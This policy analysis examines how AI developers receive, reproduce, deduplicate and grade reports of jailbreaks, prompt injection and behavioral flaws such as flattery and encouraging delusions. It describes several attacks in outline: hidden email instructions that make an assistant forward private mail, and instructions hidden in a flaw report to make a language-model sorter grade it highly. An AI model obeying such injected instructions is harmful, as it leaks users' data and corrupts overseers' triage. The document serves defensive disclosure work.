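Transluce adopted the first version of its policy in August 2026. The policy treats a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and a specific, feasible fix exists. This covers conventional weaknesses, such as data leaks, and a small minority of failed safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. The policy classifies most other problems with a model's behavior as *behavioral flaws*, which include flattery, manipulation and harmful responses to people with mental health problems.

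If Transluce found a universal jailbreak in a public chatbot, it would generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. If the jailbreak might work on other models, Transluce could warn their developers too. It could also permanently withhold dangerous details from the public. It could keep some of the attack prompts from the developer to test later whether the fix worked on examples the developer hadn't seen.

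Now suppose Transluce finds that the chatbot encourages users' delusions. Under its policy, it would decide case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If nobody knows how to fix the behavior, waiting achieves little. Publishing immediately could help people choose a safer product and would give attackers almost nothing to exploit.

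This distinction is sensible, but outsiders often can't tell whether a quick fix exists. For example, OpenAI quickly withdrew the overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025, but someone who assumed such behavior needs long-term research might have seen no point in warning the company first. Before publishing a behavioral flaw, an evaluator could give the developer a few days to say whether it can withdraw an update or adjust a filter.

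The policy also allows Transluce to skip advance notice for developers that don't offer safe harbor or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers better, but the developers' users could suffer if Transluce published a dangerous vulnerability without warning. Withholding the method would reduce that risk. Another exception favors developers, since a confidentiality agreement that Transluce signs to get special access to a system may override the 60-day limit. VulnCheck avoids this conflict by refusing programs that ban publication, but an AI evaluator who did the same might lose access needed for some tests.

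### Fear of liability as a reason for silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers stay silent for fear of negligence suits. As support, they cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm linked to frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism. The episode suggests that the company cares about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or any other developer left a report unanswered because it feared being sued.

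Silence also gives a company limited protection. The reporter still has a copy of the email, and an automated reply shows that it arrived. In a lawsuit, ignoring the warning could look worse than investigating it promptly. A cautious lawyer might still prefer silence, because an investigation would produce documents showing how dangerous the flaw was.

Vendors that mention AI in their policies promise response times about twice as often as other vendors do. If fear of liability were decisive, AI companies would probably avoid such written commitments to reporters. Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks is also hard to reconcile with a strategy of silence. This evidence weakens the liability theory without disproving it, because the promises don't show that vendors actually respond, and Anthropic opened its program under unusual outside pressure.

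A simpler explanation is that companies have too few people to answer the reports they receive. The bug hunters in the study by Akgul and colleagues complained about not getting replies in ordinary bug bounties, where companies had invited reports and already kept written records of them. An understaffed team or a mailbox nobody is responsible for would produce the same silence as a legal strategy. Internal instructions telling staff not to reply would be much stronger evidence of a legal motive than silence is.

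Fear of liability could more plausibly make replies vague. A company's lawyers might approve an acknowledgment but remove the severity rating or the explanation of what went wrong. Staff can often avoid this by sticking to facts, such as when they reproduced the behavior and when they changed a filter. Lawmakers could also bar plaintiffs from using a company's replies to good-faith reporters as proof of negligence. That might encourage fuller answers, but people harmed by a flaw would then find it harder to prove that the company had known about it.

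## What triage needs from a report, and who should grade it

A company can explain its decision on a report only if its staff have enough information to make that decision. The people who receive reports want detail, but reporters want short forms.

The table shows how Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI form and some of the forms they surveyed handle this conflict. The last column counts the kinds of information each form covers, such as severity or steps to reproduce.

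| Form | Fields | Required fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Google's AI reward program | 10–12 | 8–9 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | 13 |
| CISA | 28–45 | 18–20 | 17 |
| MITRE | 53 | 15 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | 22 |

A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more information. OpenAI's form covers more with seven fields than the AI Incident Database's does with 19, and FLARE-AI covers more than MITRE's form with little more than half as many fields. The conflict between reporters and recipients therefore comes partly from badly chosen questions.

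Companies can also ask for the basics first and request more only if the report passes an initial check, as long as staff have a way to reach the reporter. Some questions should always be optional. Academics who reviewed FLARE-AI doubted that outsiders could tell whether a flaw came from the training data or from the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. If a form forces reporters to guess, their report may go to the wrong team.

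### Facts that speed up triage

| Fact | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The flaw may exist in one version and not the next |
| Access route and mode | The website, the programming interface and another company's product may use different settings and filters |
| Reporter's country | Local law may impose duties, such as those in the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Session identifier | Staff can retrieve the exact conversation from the logs |
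| Steps, with the number of attempts | Staff can repeat the test and compare success rates |
| Expected behavior | Staff can see what the reporter thinks went wrong |
| Earlier disclosure | A public flaw is more urgent, and other recipients may already be working on it |

Reporters can easily forget to state the expected behavior because it usually seems obvious to them. But if someone submits a transcript of a chatbot explaining how to pick a lock, they could be complaining that the answer was dangerous or that it was wrong, and they could clarify which in one sentence.

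Even with a complete report, staff can't tell from the report alone whether their company accepts reports of that kind. Piao and colleagues classed 115 of their 264 vendors (44%) as "silent", meaning that these vendors accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI flaws in their policies. An analyst at such a company has no written rule for deciding whether a jailbreak or a biased answer is in scope, so two analysts may decide differently.

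### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Suppose a researcher hides instructions in an email, and the email assistant forwards private mail in 7 out of 10 trials. The observed rate is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could be quite different.

An analyst can calculate a *confidence interval*, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If the attack succeeds *x* times in *n* trials and *p* = *x*/*n*, the two ends of the interval are:

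(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 7 successes in 10 trials, this gives (0.892 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 40% to 89%, so the attack may well fall short of OpenAI's requirement. With 35 successes in 50 trials, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 56% to 81%, so the attack very probably qualifies.

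OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials. The next table shows why the number matters. It assumes that an attack passes if it succeeds in at least half of the trials.

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 trials | Chance of passing with 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 10% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% |

With ten trials, an attack with a 40% success rate would pass more than a third of the time, and one with a 60% success rate would fail about once in six. Staff could start with ten trials, decide the clear cases, and run more when the result is close. If an attack fails all ten trials, the interval for its success rate runs from zero to about 28%. That is a good reason to reject the report under OpenAI's rule, but the attack may still work on one attempt in four or five.

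These calculations assume that all trials run under the same conditions and don't affect one another. Testers should therefore start a new conversation each time, keep the same model version and settings, and count every attempt. A researcher who runs 30 trials and reports the best ten will make the attack look much more reliable than it is. At the DEF CON exercise, software recorded every prompt and answer. According to McGregor and colleagues, this kept participants from misleading the reviewers by selecting only the failures.

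A 50% threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attack works 5% of the time, a criminal who emails it to 1,000 people can expect about 50 victims. OpenAI's rule makes sense as a condition for payment, because confirming a rare failure can take hundreds of trials, but it would be a poor reason to ignore a report. Staff should consider both the success rate and the attacker's cost per attempt when they rate a flaw's severity.

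The same arithmetic applies to flaws that involve no attacker. Triagers can learn almost nothing about an image generator from one picture of a male surgeon, but if 48 of 50 pictures show men, the interval for the share of men is about 87% to 99%. The reporter also has to show that the prompts were neutral, since an unbiased system would also produce men if the prompt mentioned "his patients".

### Duplicates in different words

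Two people can report the same jailbreak with different prompts, and one person can turn a single jailbreak into dozens of reports. At DEF CON, reviewers began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and soon found that participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect more payments. They stopped paying for individual jailbreak prompts at the end of the first day.

Exact text matching would miss most such variations. Comparing reports by meaning, as FLARE-AI's testers suggested, is better, but the software could still group two prompts about the same subject that get past a filter for different reasons. It could also separate prompts about cooking and chemistry that exploit the same weakness.

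A more reliable test is to fix the first flaw and rerun the second prompt. If the prompt no longer works, the two reports probably had the same cause. However, a broad filter could block two unrelated weaknesses, and the second reporter would then lose credit for a separate discovery. Staff can reduce this risk by running the test on a copy of the model with the narrowest fix they can make, before they release a broader one.

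McGregor and colleagues suggest a public board of accepted reports, so participants can see what others have found and what a good report looks like. This suits a two-day contest on an open model. A company with an unfixed jailbreak could publish only the general type of flaw, which would give reporters less help in avoiding duplicates.

### Automated sorting

Software could do some of the first check, which would help companies that receive many machine-written reports. Mozilla's AI bounty platform, 0DIN, already scores jailbreaks automatically. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, researchers can run a model's response through a standard test before they submit it, and a score of at least 70% makes it eligible. In at least one of the tests, software looks for signs of dangerous content and gives each sign a weight.

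0DIN also rates the severity of a jailbreak method from 0 to 10. Breadth across models and vendors counts for 40% of the rating, flexibility across subjects for 30%, and the danger of the resulting outputs for 30%. Publishing these weights helps researchers by showing them in advance what the platform values. But a method that gets full marks for flexibility and danger and almost none for breadth would score only a little above 6, although it would be an emergency for the one company it affects.

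Looking for signs of danger in an answer also can't show whether its instructions would work. An answer could be convincing and full of the right terms and numbers but wrong in every step that matters. McGregor and colleagues tried several automated scoring methods at DEF CON and found them "more confusing than useful". They think the most valuable addition would have been a way for participants to label outputs by hand, for example as safe or unsafe.

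There seem to be no published error rates for the automated sorting of AI flaw reports, and a company would need to know them before relying on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are genuine, and the software passes 90% of the genuine reports and 10% of the rest. Staff would receive 140 reports, of which 45 were genuine. This would save most of their time, but the software would have rejected five genuine reports, one of which might describe the worst flaw of the year.

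The company could check by having staff read a random sample of the rejected reports. But if they read 100 of the 860 and found nothing genuine, they could be 95% confident only that all 860 included no more than about two dozen genuine reports. It would be safer to use software to decide which reports people read first, and to have a person read every report that alleges catastrophic harm.

Using a language model to sort reports adds another risk, because a report about a jailbreak usually contains the jailbreak, which may work on the sorting model too. A dishonest reporter could also hide instructions in a report telling the model to grade it highly. The sorting model should therefore not be able to close cases, pay rewards or open other files. The form could also keep the attack text in a separate field that only isolated test software reads.

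### Illegal material

For most flaws, the model's output is the best evidence. When that output is child sexual abuse material, possessing it may be a crime, even if an AI system generated it and the person holding it only wants to report the problem. Submitting the file can also count as distributing it. A company can't solve this by scanning uploads, because the file is already on its server when the scan begins. A shared form would spread the material further by sending copies to several organizations.

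The form therefore has to stop reporters before they upload such material. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for several checkpoints, including a warning when someone selects a relevant category of harm and a final confirmation that no such material is attached. Child safety organizations pointed out that reporters might file the problem under "harms to children" or human rights instead of sexual content, so the warning needs to cover those categories too.

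These organizations recommended sending reporters to specialist bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), with clear instructions on submitting evidence. Google's AI reward program sends researchers to the company's form for illegal content.

The child safety organizations also wanted reporters to be able to file a second, sanitized report with FLARE-AI. Some experts wanted this report to have no free-text boxes and to collect only the model's name and the fact that someone had flagged a risk. FLARE-AI instead ends the submission. This is safer for the people running the form, but the developer then depends on the specialist body to pass on the warning. A notice with no free text or attachments would carry little legal risk and could prompt the developer to start its own investigation through lawful channels.

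### Microsoft's severity classification

Once staff have confirmed a flaw, they need to decide how serious it is. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) added AI to its published guide to vulnerability severity so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. The table shows some of the guide's grades, which run from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical.

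| Problem | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions leak another user's data or act on that user's behalf | The victim does nothing | Critical |
| The same attack | The victim has to click | Important |
| Hidden instructions only change the model's output | Any | Content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
| An attacker tampers with training data | The model makes decisions about other users or shows them content | Critical |
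| The same tampering | Only the attacker sees the results | Low |
| An attacker copies a model's parameters or design | They are confidential | Critical |
| The same copying | They are already public | Low |
| An attacker extracts the system prompt | Any | Out of scope |

Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out. Reporters can check some grades themselves. If the email assistant forwards private mail before the victim clicks anything, the starting grade is Critical, and a Microsoft analyst who called it Low would have to explain why. Other grades depend on facts that outsiders lack. For example, the grade for reconstructing training data depends on how confidential Microsoft considers that data.

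The classification is much less useful for content. Microsoft assesses content issues under its principles for responsible AI, and the guide assigns them no grade, whether a jailbreak produces a rude poem or instructions for a biological weapon. The bounty platform Intigriti similarly considers the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) right for many AI security findings but not for AI safety. Intigriti sells reporting services, but its distinction fits the examples in Microsoft's guide.

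### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and rates them from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's partners on the project include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026).

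Graders score a jailbreak on four points and add up the scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up. If the gain is zero, grading stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or types of attack the jailbreak works on. One that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
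- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the jailbreak to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak.

The total sets a minimum level. Graders can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak reveals a critical vulnerability in widely used software, but they can't lower it. This rule limits one way a company could play down a report. But the four scores still require judgment, so a company that wanted a low grade could get one by making each score low.

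Capability gain depends on what is already available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in popular software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same result today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

Comparing a jailbreak with the help attackers can get elsewhere is a sensible way to measure its added danger. But when many models are equally vulnerable, each developer could say that its own jailbreak adds little, and nobody would have a high-severity flaw to fix. Graders could avoid this by also scoring what the model enabled without the comparison. That second score would show developers which problems they need to solve together.

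Scoring a secret jailbreak lower on discoverability is reasonable for deciding how quickly to respond. But if a company based rewards on the same total score, a researcher who kept a jailbreak secret would earn less than one whose method had leaked. Anthropic's open cyber program doesn't have this problem yet because it pays nothing, but a paid program should leave discoverability out of the reward.

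In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four points. A common scale would make it harder for two companies to give the same jailbreak very different grades, provided they interpret the scale the same way. The best way to check this would be for graders at several companies to rate the same reports independently and publish how often they agree.

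The biased image generator fits neither Microsoft's table nor the CJS scale because it involves no attacker. Microsoft's table has no grade for a biological jailbreak, and the CJS scale covers only cyberattacks.

### Harm to one person and harm to society

FLARE-AI originally had a single severity scale. Academics objected that flattery and subtle misinformation can seem minor in one conversation but become severe when millions of people encounter them. Longpre and colleagues therefore split it into separate assessments of severity for individuals and for society.

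Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users slightly exaggerates the risks of a vaccine, and one user in 10,000 skips the vaccine as a result, leaving 10,000 people unvaccinated. Now suppose another chatbot very occasionally persuades someone in a mental health crisis to stop taking medication. Few people are at risk, but one of them could die. Both flaws might score as moderate on a single scale, which would hide the first flaw's reach and the second's severity.

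The two assessments also need different information. The reporter can describe what happened to one person, and a doctor could judge how dangerous it was. Only the developer is likely to know how many people use the affected feature and how often the behavior appears in its logs. The reporter's answer about society is therefore a rough estimate. Staff should replace it with their own figures and explain why if they lower it.

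### How reviewers graded reports at DEF CON

The 2024 exercise on the OLMo model is the best-documented attempt to grade AI flaw reports in public. Volunteers advocated for the participants, but a panel decided what to accept. Its members came from OLMo's developer and from the UL Research Institutes, which worked on the model's safety. McGregor and colleagues, who ran the panel, call it a vendor panel, while Longpre and colleagues misleadingly call it an independent adjudication panel.

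Participants received a rubric with three questions: whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. Reviewers gave a report a full review only if it passed quick initial checks, which kept the work manageable for a small team.

The reviewers changed the rules during the event. At first they rejected single examples, which frustrated security specialists who were used to proving a bug with one demonstration. They then introduced the $50 payments, along with $500 awards for evidence of a systematic failure. Later they excluded single jailbreak prompts.

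One security engineer experienced all of these changes. His early reports failed because each showed only one successful prompt. The $50 payments kept him interested, and the later exclusion annoyed him again, but after several conversations with the panel he learned to demonstrate general failures. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the prize money paid, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

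His success reflects personal help as much as the rubric. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without the chance to work through problems with participants face to face. An online program would need good examples and prompt replies to replace that help. It should also avoid changing its criteria midway, or at least grade each report under the rules in force when the reporter sent it.

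Other problems would have been just as hard for an independent panel. Most reports concerned ways to get harmful output, and the reviewers often had to decide what counted as harmful. Whether an answer was dangerous could depend on what the user meant to do with it, and some images or statements are illegal in one country and acceptable in another. In several cases a spot check showed that a participant's data contradicted their own argument.

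The panel also needed specialists. It had legal experts on hand, and its members had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could grade everything partly because the participants were all hackers with similar interests. They advise developers to consider prohibiting any use of a model if they can't judge flaw reports about that use, and to train the model to refuse requests for it.

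Under this advice, a developer could get rid of embarrassing reports by changing the documentation, so the refusals are essential. If a company says its chatbot is not for medical advice but the chatbot keeps giving it, a report of dangerous advice should still count.

### The case for company graders

Companies have good reasons to grade reports themselves. Their staff can see the logs, the filters and the number of users, and they know which other defenses an attacker would still have to get past. At DEF CON, the vendor's panel discovered the faulty connection between OLMo and its safety filter, which outsiders couldn't see. Staff can also start on a fix while still deciding on a grade, and fewer people see dangerous material if it stays inside the company.

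Outsiders may also overestimate a flaw. Researchers who hope for a reward or public attention benefit from a high severity grade, much as companies benefit from a low one. The US Commerce Department and Anthropic judged the same jailbreak of Fable 5 very differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the department restricted the model after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models and judged the jailbreak minor.

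Anthropic may well have been right, but it had a strong interest in that conclusion while its product was unavailable. An independent grader could have run the same comparison on the other models and given the government a more credible answer.

### The case for independent graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Companies often use rubrics that reporters can't see. A flaw that one developer treats as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow with another", they write. They also cite the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose expert panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. That grade indicates "little external input", but it covers much more than jailbreak reports.

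Companies do have this incentive, but there is little evidence of how often they act on it. When developers dispute the severity of findings from Gleave's organization, the developers may be grading too low or his testers too high. The same uncertainty applies to bug hunters' complaints about lowered severity ratings.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a report meets it. For biology, they suggest building on BioTIER, an existing standard.

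A published rubric costs less than the independent appeals and clearinghouse they also propose, and it would make both work better, since an appeal means little if nobody knows the standard. For biological weapons, a company may have to keep some details of the rubric private, but it could still show them to the independent expert and publish the general criteria.

Appeals alone would give a distorted picture of a company's grading, because people appeal only when they think a grade is too low and the dispute is worth their time. A company could also send outside experts a random sample of its reports with the original grades removed. Suppose the experts disagreed with 20 of the grades and rated 15 of those flaws higher than the company had. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the experts would rate 15 or more of the 20 higher only about 2% of the time. That would be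 much better evidence of under-grading than a few angry posts from reporters.

Independent experts also need protection from pressure. If a developer chooses and pays its own expert, a strict one may not be hired again. A shared fund could pay experts instead, and a coordinator could assign each case to an expert from a list that both researchers and companies have approved. Experts would have to withdraw from cases involving a former employer or a product they had been paid to test.

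Grading should be split among different people. Anyone with access to the model can measure how often an attack works. A chemist or doctor from outside the company can judge how dangerous the output is, and company staff can report how many users the model has and what other defenses are in place. The outside expert should be able to see the company's evidence, since the company could otherwise lower any grade by claiming that a secret filter would have stopped the attack.

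An appeal may take weeks, which is too long to leave a dangerous jailbreak unfixed. Until the appeal ends, the company should respond as if the higher of the two grades were correct. It can temporarily tighten a filter and loosen it again if the expert agrees that the danger was small. For the most serious flaws, this precaution is usually worth the inconvenience to users.
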